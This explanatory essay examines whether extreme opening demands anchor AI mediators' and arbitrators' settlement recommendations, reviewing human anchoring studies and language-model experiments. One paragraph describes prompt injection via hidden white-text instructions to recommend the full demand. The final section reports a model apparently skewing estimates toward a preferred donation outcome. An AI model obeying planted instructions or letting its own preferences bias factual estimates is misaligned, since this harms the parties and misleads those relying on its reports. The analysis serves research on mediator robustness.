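# Numeric anchors and extreme opening demands in submissions read by AI mediators

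## How a stated figure can enter an AI mediator's recommendation

A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one, whereas an arbitrator decides the outcome. Over the last few years, researchers and dispute-resolution bodies have begun using large language models to do all or much of both jobs. An *AI mediator* is a language model that reads both parties' submissions and recommends terms. If it can bind the parties to those terms, it is an *AI arbitrator*.

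In the simplest procedure, the claimant and the respondent each write a *submission*, a statement of facts and arguments that usually includes a figure. The claimant's figure is the *demand*, and the respondent's is the *counteroffer*. An operator places both submissions in the model's input, below an instruction to propose a fair settlement. The model then writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. The answer gives an amount, the *recommendation*, and the reasons for it.

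All those fragments depend on text that includes the demand, along with the invoices and contract clauses, and no step in the procedure excludes the demand while the model works out the loss. A model might still disregard it, but human jurors and judges often fail to disregard such figures. Researchers have started to look for the same weakness in language models, though mostly on pricing and estimation tasks rather than in mediations.

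### What existing systems give the model to read

Some systems give the model the parties' claims before the established facts. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a simulation in which language models play both the parties and the mediator. It uses 330 real civil cases from a database that the Supreme People's Court of China released. The mediator first gets a short account of the dispute, and the parties state their positions and claims. The mediator then receives the established facts and drafts a preliminary solution, which the parties bargain over. This sequence follows a dispute resolution handbook written for humans and is a sensible way to get people talking. However, it also puts any amount a party has claimed in the text before the model starts to weigh the facts.

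The model's input is quite different in a live chat. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had human sellers argue with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. One model followed the conversation and rated, from one to ten, whether to step in, and a score above seven prompted a larger model to write a message. The mediator could see the dialogue so far and how each side had divided 100 points among the issues. Its instructions included unreasonable demands as a reason to intervene. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly better than the novice humans did, but we can learn little about the effect of figures from this experiment, because the only refund options were none, partial and full, and the mediator never had to recommend an amount.

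Claudius ADR, an experimental service, recommends a settlement figure. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a blog post online by May 2025, describes how it works. A series of prompts takes a model through the mediation bundle, the file of documents prepared for the mediator. The model summarises the dispute, lists the possible outcomes at trial and estimates the probability of each. It then multiplies each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and suggests a figure. For each of twelve anonymised past disputes, the suggested figure was within 10% of the real settlement.

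The match is impressive, although the service's creator was still adjusting the prompts during testing. But it is very weak evidence about anchoring. The real settlements came from negotiations in which the parties had presumably named their own figures. If the bundles quoted those figures (this is unclear from the post), a model influenced by them would have looked more accurate on this test, because the same figures had already influenced the human negotiators.

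The system with the most detailed public rules belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of arbitration and mediation. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the system's launch on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, without a hearing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report from May, noted that the tool had issued no awards as of March, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The AAA's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now offers it for commercial cases too. Despite the tool's name, the model drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes whatever needs changing and signs it.

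The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version effective from 18 February, require a claimant, when it files the case, to state the amount of money or other remedy it wants. Its full submission comes later, with a written statement, evidence and legal authority, and the respondent's is due ten business days after that. The claimant may then reply. The model considers only what the submissions contain, so the rules leave it unclear whether the amount on the filing form reaches the model directly. This hardly matters in practice, because either party may attach its filing documents to its submission, and the claimant can write the amount into its statement. Filing a larger claim also costs no more, since the charge is a flat $2,500.

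Once the submissions are in, the model summarises the claims and the evidence, and the parties check the summaries. These probably repeat the figure demanded, since a claimant would surely object if it were left out. The model then analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages. According to the American Arbitration Association, the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. If a demand has pulled the draft award upwards, the respondent therefore can't object to the draft, and the human arbitrator starts from the raised amount. An experienced arbitrator would catch an absurd award, but would find it much harder to catch one that is somewhat too high and comes with plausible reasons.

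### Anchors, and two things that resemble them

Suppose a supplier delivers faulty shelving that collapses, and the buyer's loss, based on the facts, is about 40,000 euros. The buyer demands 60,000, and the model recommends 44,000. The buyer then changes only the demand, to 240,000, and resubmits. This time the model recommends 62,000.

In this example the demand has acted as an *anchor*, a stated number that draws a later estimate towards itself by more than its value as evidence warrants. A demand can carry some information, because claimants often know things about their losses that a stranger does not. But here the model has the same record of the loss in both runs, and changing the demand from 60,000 to 240,000 adds nothing to that record.

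The model's *blind estimate* is the amount it would reach from the facts alone, without seeing a demand or a counteroffer. For the shelving, a model that reads the facts competently should estimate about 40,000.

An *extreme demand* is one well outside the range that the stated facts could support. *Rethinking the aggressive opening offer in mediation* (Bogdanoff, 2026) similarly distinguishes aggressive openings in human mediations from extreme ones, which are no longer based on any defensible assessment of the risks of going to court. The buyer who asks for 60,000 is being aggressive, perhaps stretching the repair costs and hoping for a generous court, but a demand for 240,000 is extreme because no reading of the facts supports it.

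Anchoring is easily confused with persuasion by argument because the two usually occur together in real submissions. Suppose the buyer adds a page saying that the collapse closed the shop for three weeks and cost 100,000 euros in sales. If the model now recommends more, it may be right or wrong, but it is responding to a factual claim. The supplier can contest that claim by asking for the sales records or pointing out that the shop was open on the second day. If the buyer states only a figure, the supplier can protest that 240,000 is too much but has no supporting claim to disprove. A claimant who really wants 240,000 will usually give reasons for it, some of them perhaps good. Comparing modest and ambitious submissions from real cases therefore cannot isolate anchoring, which requires changing the figure while leaving the rest of the text the same.

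Hidden instructions are a separate problem. A party might use white type on a white page to hide an instruction that the model recommend the full demand. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it exploits a model's tendency to follow commands wherever they appear in its input. An operator can forbid such a line, search for it, delete it and penalise the party who wrote it. These measures don't work for a demand, because the other side can read it, it contains no command, and the AAA's rules require a claimant who wants money to state an amount in order to file. Software that searches for hidden commands will not flag it. The claimant may not even be acting in bad faith, since many sincerely believe in figures that the facts cannot support.

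### The anchoring index

The size of the pull has a simple measure, the *anchoring index*. It takes two runs that differ only in the demand:

anchoring index = (recommendation under the high demand − recommendation under the low demand) ÷ (high demand − low demand)

For the shelving this gives (62,000 − 44,000) ÷ (240,000 − 60,000), which is 18,000 ÷ 180,000, or 0.10. An index of 0 means that the demand had no effect on the recommendation, and an index of 1 means that the recommendation rises euro for euro with the demand, as it would if the model copied the number. At 0.10, the recommendation gives the buyer ten cents more for each additional euro demanded.

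An extreme demand can raise a mediator's recommendation through a calculation that seems careful. Suppose the model reasons as Claudius ADR does, listing outcomes and weighting them by probability, and one outcome is "the buyer wins in full". If the model values that outcome at whatever the buyer has demanded, and gives it a one-in-ten chance regardless of the sum, each extra euro of demand adds ten cents to the expected value. The mistake is keeping the probability fixed, because a court is far less likely to award 240,000 euros for a 40,000-euro loss than to award 60,000. The arithmetic shows that this error is possible, but not that models actually make it.

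Because the index is built from differences, a model's general tendency to recommend high amounts does not affect it. Adding 5,000 euros to every recommendation would leave the index unchanged. For the same reason, the index does not measure whether either recommendation was right. Checking that requires comparing the recommendations with the facts or, where nobody knows the true loss, with a blind estimate. If the true loss in the example is 40,000 euros, the first recommendation is 4,000 too high and the second is 22,000 too high.

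Both runs also have to use the same version of the same model. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment by staff of Kleros, a company whose platform uses panels of crowdsourced jurors to decide disputes. They gave language models 99 real complaints from customers of a cryptocurrency exchange and the instructions the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in fourteen. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, decided eleven cases differently from Opus 4.7, ten of them for the company instead of the customer. The models only picked a winner and did not set an amount, so the experiment did not test anchoring. But a tester who ran the low demand on one version and the high demand on the next could easily mistake a difference this large between versions for the effect of an anchor. A single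 model's answers can also vary between runs, so each recommendation in the formula is best taken as an average over many runs.

The index measures only the direct effect of a demand on the model, because everything else is kept constant. In the shelving example the supplier's submission is the same in both runs, whereas under the AAA's timetable the respondent writes after reading the claimant's submission and can react to the demand. Bogdanoff notes that lawyers often meet an aggressive opening with an aggressive counteroffer, meant to neutralise the first number by setting up a competing one. The full effect of making the demand in a live case could therefore be smaller, or just different.

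Parties could measure the effect of a stated figure themselves. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* (2026), a companion to the AI arbitrator, lets one party upload both sides' materials and returns a simulated, non-binding decision. In principle, a lawyer could run the same case with a demand of 60,000 and again with 240,000 to see whether the award changes. The lawyer might do this to expose a flaw in the tool, or equally to find out how much to ask for.

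The shift in the recommendation equals the index multiplied by the gap between the two demands, and the claimant chooses that gap. An index of 0.10 is therefore a minor defect for modest demands but can be a serious one for extreme demands. If the buyer had gone from 60,000 to 70,000 euros, the same index would have moved the recommendation by only 1,000. In the example, the shift is 18,000 euros, or 45% of the entire loss. A model with an index of 0.50 would shift by only 10,000 if the two demands were 20,000 apart. In a large commercial case, adding 5 million euros to the demand would add 500,000 to the recommendation, provided that the index stayed at 0.10 for a demand of that size. Two runs cannot establish that it would, because they give only the average pull between the two demands tested.

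## What demands do to human jurors, judges and arbitrators

Psychologists and legal scholars have been running versions of the shelving test on people since at least the 1980s. They write up one case, change a number in it and give the versions to different groups. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe an experiment from 1989 in which John Malouff and Nicola Schutte gave mock jurors a case about a debilitating leg injury. The defendant had admitted liability, so the jurors only had to set the damages. Everyone read the same facts, but the amount that the plaintiff's lawyer requested differed between four groups:

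| Amount requested | Mean award | Anchoring index from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $90,333 | none |
| $300,000 | $188,462 | 0.49 |
| $500,000 | $282,868 | 0.47 |
| $700,000 | $421,538 | 0.69 |

From the first group to the last, the request rose from $100,000 to $700,000 and the mean award rose by about $331,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.55. The index is highest between the last two groups, so the effect of raising the request had not weakened by $700,000.

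### Jurors

The best-known experiment on how demands affect jurors is "The More You Ask For, the More You Get", by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996). *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, by Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), quotes that title as a summary of the problem. According to *Blind or Biased?*, Englich's 2006 review of anchoring in court, larger requests raised both the compensation that jurors awarded in personal injury cases and their estimates of the probability that the defendant had caused the injuries. I find the second effect stranger, because the sum a plaintiff wants is no evidence of who caused the harm.

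Unlike mock jurors, who read a summary, real jurors sit through a trial and then deliberate. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2011) studied the deliberations of real juries that awarded damages to 33 plaintiffs in 31 cases. The jurors were critical of the figures lawyers suggested. Requests for pain and suffering drew more negative reactions and had less influence than requests for losses backed by more objective evidence.

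A jury that awards roughly what the plaintiff asked for in lost wages may simply have believed the pay records that usually come with such a request. This could explain why awards for pain didn't follow the lawyer's number more closely than awards for lost wages, even though jurors have little else to go on when they value pain. Diamond and colleagues observed real trials and could not hold the evidence constant while changing the request, so their results don't give an anchoring index for either kind of loss. They do suggest that jurors can notice a self-serving figure and discount it, at least in part.

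Some American lawyers now worry about small numbers as well. Shaw and Larson (2026), in *Requesting Less, Winning More*, describe plaintiffs' lawyers who withdraw a low claim for economic losses so that the jury never hears the figure. The judge then excludes the past medical bills as irrelevant, and the jury has only the pain and suffering to value. Large awards often follow, but lawyers choose the cases in which they try this, so the awards alone can't show that leaving out the number raised them.

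### Judges

Legal training doesn't seem to reduce the effect of anchors much. In an experiment that Orr and Guthrie recount, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave trial judges a long account of a road accident and asked them to set compensation. Some judges learned that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, and others learned only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money. The mean award was $2.21 million in the first group and $808,000 in the second, even though the rules of evidence bar judges from using figures from settlement talks at trial.

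The medians were much closer, at $1 million and $700,000. The typical award therefore differed by about $300,000 between the groups, while a few awards in the first group must have been very large. A plaintiff who names an extreme figure is partly gambling on getting a judge who will make such an award.

Low figures can also reduce awards. Federal courts can hear some cases only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The same researchers had some judges first rule on a frivolous motion claiming that a serious injury case did not meet this requirement. These judges awarded 29% less than judges who saw no motion, according to *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, the researchers' post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

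German researchers have found the same pattern in criminal sentencing. Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler gave judges a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 2 or 34 months in prison. The average sentences were just under 19 months and nearly 30 months respectively, an index of roughly a third. Because a prosecutor's demand might carry some professional judgement, Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later had junior lawyers roll dice to produce the demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to give either three months or nine. Although 79% of participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave longer sentences than those who rolled three.

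Englich adds that experienced judges in these studies were as biased as junior lawyers, but felt more certain of their answers. This is a little worrying for the American Arbitration Association's procedure, which relies on a human arbitrator to correct the model's draft.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, report that a street address influenced the judgments of 563 judges from numerous jurisdictions. The blog post gives figures for 526 judges, who had to fine a bar for breaking a noise ordinance. Half read about "Roadhouse 58" and half about "Roadhouse 11,866", each named after its address. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges fined the bar exactly $11,866.

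On those medians the index is only about 0.06, and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.04). A noise fine also has no natural amount, so the judges had very little to guide them. Still, no judge could have thought the address was relevant to the noise. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, had earlier found similar effects from less arbitrary sources among over six hundred trial judges in three countries. For example, judges awarded more compensation after learning of a legal cap on damages, and gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

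### Arbitrators

*Are Arbitrators Human?* (Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2016) tested elite commercial arbitrators for three common errors, including confirmation bias but not anchoring, and found that they did about as well as judges. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, 2017) tested anchoring, using responses from 262 people with experience as international arbitrators who attended a professional congress in Miami in 2014.

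In one of their problems, a state had expropriated beachfront land from a developer. Both sides agreed that the state owed compensation and submitted credible expert reports on the amount. The state's valuation was always $1 million. The developer claimed $10 million in one version and $50 million in the other, and the mean awards were $5.8 million and $24.8 million, respectively. The index comes to 0.47.

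I would not count all of that as anchoring. A credible expert report is evidence, and an arbitrator who can't tell which expert is right has some reason to award more when one of them values the land at $50 million. Both averages lie close to halfway between the two valuations, but only two of the 98 arbitrators chose the exact midpoint, while 26 adopted the developer's valuation and 13 the state's. Anyone who averages an AI mediator's recommendations over many runs should check whether the runs are split the same way.

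The second problem used a number that was not evidence. A government raid had wrecked a small law firm's foreign office, and the arbitrators had to set damages for harms such as lost reputation. They also read that a colleague at dinner had mentioned an American judgment about the bombing of a ship. One group read no amount for that judgment, and the other three read $1 million, $50 million or $300 million. The median award was $100,000 in the no-amount and $1 million groups, and $1 million in the $50 million and $300 million groups.

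The anchoring index is misleading here. It is only about 0.04 when calculated from the mean awards for the $1 million and $300 million groups, which suggests a small effect even though the median award rose tenfold.

A few arbitrators made huge awards, which made the data noisy. The group that read no amount had a higher mean award ($10.3 million) than the group that read $50 million ($5.5 million). Franck and colleagues found a clear overall difference between the groups after moving the most extreme awards closer to the rest, but a test that used only the awards' ranking fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Nearly a fifth of the arbitrators complained that they had too little information to work with. They would have had far more in a real arbitration, which might have weakened the effect.

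### The size of the effect across studies

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. In studies with a control group that saw no anchor, *d* was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies without one, *d* was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). The second figure should be larger because these studies typically compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two pull answers in opposite directions.

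If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that the average person who saw a high anchor gave a larger figure than about 72% of those who saw none. With a *d* of 0.91, the average person who saw a high anchor gave a larger figure than about 82% of those who saw a low one. These effects are substantial but probably somewhat inflated, since Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't.

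Comparing these values with results from a language model is risky, because *d* divides the shift in awards by their standard deviation. Suppose judges' awards for the collapsed shelving had a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. A *d* of 0.58 would then be a shift of 11,600 euros. If a model's recommendations had a standard deviation of only 2,000 euros from run to run, the same shift would give a *d* of 5.8, and the model would look ten times as biased as the judges even though both had shifted by the same amount. The anchoring index avoids this problem if the judges and the model see the same demands.

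### Negotiators, and who resembles a mediator

In the classic experiments on opening offers in bargaining, Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler (2001) had business students conduct simulated negotiations and examined how the first offer related to the outcome. Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis includes three small samples from this work, in which the correlation between the opening figure and the outcome was between 0.30 and 0.40. Across all 16 articles in the analysis, the correlation was 0.497.

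Orr and Guthrie translate this correlation of 0.497 into about fifty cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer. That conversion holds only if opening offers and final prices vary by the same amount, and opening offers could easily vary more. If their standard deviation were twice as large, a correlation of 0.5 would mean 25 cents per dollar. So 0.497 is not directly comparable to the anchoring indices above.

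Their comparison between kinds of negotiation is more useful. The correlation was 0.54 when the opening figure was the only prominent price and 0.38 when negotiators also knew something about the other side's position. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the direction makes sense, because people with more information should rely less on the first number.

Jurors, judges and arbitrators are a better model for a mediator than negotiators are, because they have no share in the money and are supposed to set an amount from the evidence. Negotiators have a stake in the outcome, and a buyer who pays more after a high opening offer may be responding sensibly, since buyers can learn something from an offer about what the seller might accept. The closest comparison is probably with the judges and arbitrators in the experiments, who read a short written file and wrote down a figure, much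 as an AI mediator does. But a mediator has to find terms that both sides will accept, and so may have some reason to consider what each side is asking for. None of these experiments tested human mediators.

### Why a number pulls

Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and the main explanations have different implications for a reader that is not human.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The average estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. Tversky and Kahneman favoured *insufficient adjustment* as the explanation: people start from the number, move towards something plausible and stop too soon. If they stop because thinking is hard work, paying them for accuracy should weaken the effect, but in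 most experiments it has not. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

This account predicts that a demand will influence a language model most when the model starts from the demand and subtracts from it. The demand should have much less effect on a model that adds up the invoices from zero, and giving the model room for longer calculations should also reduce the effect.

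The second explanation is *selective recall*, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Considering whether a number could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then influence the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The question affected later estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width, which is hard to explain if the effect comes from the number alone. Selective recall could also explain Chapman and Bornstein's result about causation, since a juror who has been considering why a plaintiff might deserve a very large award has probably been thinking about the facts that look worst for the defendant.

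The evidence for this account has weakened, however. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a recent meta-analysis, cites a 2019 paper by Adam Harris and colleagues on failures to replicate one of the theory's key results. Under the theory, comparing the anchor with the true amount should trigger the recall, but Bystranowski and colleagues found no larger effects in studies that first asked people to make this comparison.

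A language model has the whole file in its input, so it doesn't need to recall the facts of the case. But a high demand could still change which facts it gives weight to. If so, the effect should be strongest where the evidence is mixed and close to zero where one undisputed invoice establishes the loss. The model's reasons should also change along with its figure, and perhaps its view of who was at fault.

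On the third account, people treat the number as a *hint* because they assume that nobody would mention a figure without a reason. That assumption is more sensible for a house's list price than for a figure from an opponent in a lawsuit, and it can't explain the effect of the loaded dice. Englich and Mussweiler also found that judges followed a sentencing demand from a first-year computer science student. Treating the number as a hint may strengthen the anchoring effect in people, but the effect occurs without it.

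A language model might be more inclined than people to treat a demand as evidence of what a claim is worth, since it was trained on human writing in which large claims and large awards presumably tend to go together. If so, the demand should lose most of its influence when the operator tells the model that the figure came from dice, or from a claimant who always asks for five times the loss.

The roadhouse result doesn't fit any of these accounts well. A street address is an unlikely starting point for a fine, it brings no facts about noise to mind, and nobody would take it as a hint. The result looks more like *numeric priming*, in which a number fresh in the mind affects the next number a person produces, regardless of what either number refers to. The Brandenburg Gate result shows that priming alone cannot explain anchoring in people. Priming would be easy to test in a language model by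 keeping the demand the same and changing the case number at the top of the file from 58 to 11,866.

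## Whether stated numbers move language models

Experiments on language models use the same design as those on jurors and judges, but they are much cheaper to run because an experimenter can ask a model the same question a hundred times, in a fresh conversation each time. But the tasks so far have mostly involved trivia questions, grades and prices, and none of the experiments below involves a mediation.

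### Trivia questions with a number attached

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers), drafted candidate questions from a few human examples. Human annotators kept the questions that had a checkable answer but that common models could not already answer correctly, and looked up the true values.

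Sixty of the questions come with a relevant number. For example, the model must first say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and is then asked how many it has. The other forty come with an irrelevant number. For example, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 just before it is asked how much a pelican weighs.

Most models answered each question 100 times per condition. For the relevant numbers, Huang and colleagues calculated the anchoring index from the median answers with a high number and with a low one. Similar experiments on people usually give an index of about 0.4 to 0.6.

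| Model | Anchoring index, relevant number | Questions clearly anchored, relevant number | Questions clearly anchored, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
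| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models are at least as prone to anchoring as people. The table supports this only narrowly, because just six of the eleven models have an index above 0.4. All six are small models. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models fall below the human range.

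Even the lowest index in the table, 0.28, would matter in a dispute. If it applied to the collapsed shelving, raising the demand from 60,000 to 240,000 euros would add about 50,000 euros to the recommendation, more than the whole loss. The percentages in the third column also use a high threshold, counting a question as clearly anchored only if its index exceeds 0.4. A question with the shelving example's index of 0.10 would count as unaffected.

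On the other hand, the average index is probably a little too high. On a few questions, some models gave lower answers after the higher number, which makes the index negative. Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign before averaging, so two questions with indexes of 0.2 and −0.2 average 0.2 instead of zero, even though the number has no consistent effect.

If a model treated a number only as a hint about the answer, a number from a slot machine should have no effect. The two smallest models shifted their answers on more than 60% of the slot-machine questions, which looks like numeric priming. GPT-4o and the reasoning models shifted on 5% to 15%, compared with about a third when the number was relevant. The two columns use different cut-offs, so the comparison is rough, but in the stronger models most of the effect seems to depend on the number being relevant to the question, as a demand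 always is.

### Whether reasoning helps

The two reasoning models have the lowest indices, which fits the prediction that room for longer calculations should weaken an anchor. But they are also far larger than most of the others and had different training, so the table can't show that reasoning caused the lower indices. Comparisons within one model are more convincing, and Huang and colleagues ran several on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while looking for a remedy.

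The most successful remedy was to have the model set out a standard for judging the question before it answered. This cut the index from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen. With slot-machine numbers, however, the share of clearly anchored questions rose from 35% to 50% in Qwen.

The other remedies did less, and some backfired. Asking the models to think carefully before answering barely changed either one's index. Giving Qwen a second turn to improve its answer raised its index to 0.56. Supplying helpful background knowledge raised the share of slot-machine questions on which Llama's answer moved from 29% to 62%, for no obvious reason. Further training on answers given without an anchor left both models' indices almost unchanged.

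These were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they were instructed to answer briefly and avoid full sentences. An AI mediator normally writes an analysis before it names an amount. If working through the question weakens the anchor's effect, the indices for the non-reasoning models overstate how far an anchor would move the same models if they had a case file and room to write.

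### Certainty and accuracy

The effect of a number differs greatly between questions, which the average index doesn't show. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tried to predict which questions a number would affect. They took 50 questions from a public collection of anchoring experiments on people and added a sentence before each about a slot machine stopping on a number. For example, the question of how old Gandhi was when he died followed a sentence in which the machine stopped on 64 or 79. A control version left out the slot machine.

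The study tested six models of seven or eight billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. Each set of three included a base model trained only to continue text, a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions, and a distilled model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

Owusu and Feldman gave the models nine candidate answers, rather than letting them write their own, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every candidate. A model's *certainty* on a question was the highest probability it assigned to any candidate in the control version. Its accuracy was how close its average answer came to the truth. The effect of the slot machine was the share of probability that moved between candidates.

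Models moved less when they were more certain, with about 0.04 less probability shifting for a one-standard-deviation increase in certainty (p = 0.001). Accuracy had no significant further effect once certainty was accounted for (p = 0.48), so a model that was confidently wrong held its position as well as one that was confidently right. The main results held when the experimenters repeated the test on 99 questions.

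Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a number doubles the odds of one candidate over another. If the model starts at 50% for each, the favoured candidate rises to 67%, a move of 17 percentage points. If the favoured candidate starts at 5%, the same doubling raises it to only about 10%. A model with most of its probability on one answer will therefore move less even when the number changes the odds by the same factor. This hardly matters to the parties, who care about how far the recommendation moves, but it makes the result weak evidence that confident models have any special defence against anchors.

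A model that resists anchors can also be wrong. If it misreads the lease and estimates with high confidence that the shelving buyer lost only 10,000 euros, a demand for 240,000 may barely change its recommendation. The model would then score very well on the anchoring index, even though the buyer would receive 30,000 euros too little.

High numbers had more effect than low ones, most clearly in the instruction-tuned models, which were the closest of the six to what an operator would use. In these models, high numbers raised the average answer on 78% to 86% of questions, while low numbers lowered it on only 50% to 64%, and 50% is no better than chance. If the same held in disputes, a claimant would gain more by raising a demand than a respondent would by lowering a counteroffer. But both numbers in each pair were candidate answers, and plausible ones in the Gandhi example, so the experiment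 provides little evidence about extreme figures.

### Models that grade

Mediating is more like grading than answering trivia questions, because a grader also reads a document and turns a judgement about it into a number. Many companies now use language models to score the output of other models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a later one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality.

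Each model graded every text under three conditions. In the first, it was given only the task, the text and the marking guidance. In the second, it was also told that the text was a revision. The third added which attempt this was and what score an earlier attempt had received. The experimenters drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, regardless of the text's quality, and nothing in the prompt indicated this. With 100 calls for each combination, at four settings of the randomness in the model's output, there were 192,000 evaluations in total.

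Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. It was close to zero for two Llama models, and for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, it was too small to distinguish from no effect. Because many texts scored near the pass mark, small drops could greatly reduce the pass rate, which fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

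The difference between the first and third conditions may not all be anchoring, because the third condition adds the word "revision", an attempt number and the earlier score, any of which could lower a grade. Comparing the third condition with the second doesn't solve the problem, because the attempt number still appears in only one of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, so it indicated that someone had already failed the work. In the shelving dispute, this would be like telling the mediator that the claim was a resubmission and that a previous mediator had valued it at 12,000 euros. A lower recommendation might then reflect trust in the previous mediator's judgment rather than anchoring.

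Kapetanovic and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for GPT-4.1 on two of the texts by staying within the third condition and changing only the earlier score, using scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27 points, an anchoring index of 0.27.

On a piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score seemed to matter little. Without an earlier score, GPT-4.1 gave the piece a 5 with a probability of 93%. With one, it almost always gave a score that began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If a demand worked the same way, making one would have some effect, but making it larger would gain the claimant little. Two texts and one model are too few to show which pattern is more common.

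The same problem arises with labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 real marketing messages that an older model had misclassified in a compliance check. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the errors when it worked from scratch, but only 11% when the prompt included the older model's wrong label. Demands come with assertions about fault, and a model might give weight to those too, although they come from an opponent rather than a supposedly neutral source.

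### A more recent model

The models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent anchoring in a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, though the study was designed to test whether a model's own preferences bias its estimates. The researchers asked for quantities that nobody knows, such as the number of half-double crochet stitches in all the shawls that German citizens own. They added a note to the prompt saying that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a stated threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise.

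The threshold was normally the median of the answers the model gave without the note. In a further test, Betley and colleagues set it at the 20th or 80th percentile of those answers. On the crochet question, when a low estimate would trigger the good donation, Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates with the higher threshold. Betley and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring but don't quantify it.

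The donation could also explain the shift. In the main experiment, about nine in ten of Opus 4.8's estimates landed on the side that helped the good cause. A model that leans towards staying below the threshold has to give very low estimates when the threshold is at the 20th percentile, but can give almost any of its usual answers when it is at the 80th. Its estimates would therefore rise with the threshold even if the number itself had no anchoring effect. Stating a threshold with no donation attached would separate the two explanations. The result shows that a stated figure can accompany large shifts in a recent model's estimates, but not how much of the shift is due to anchoring.

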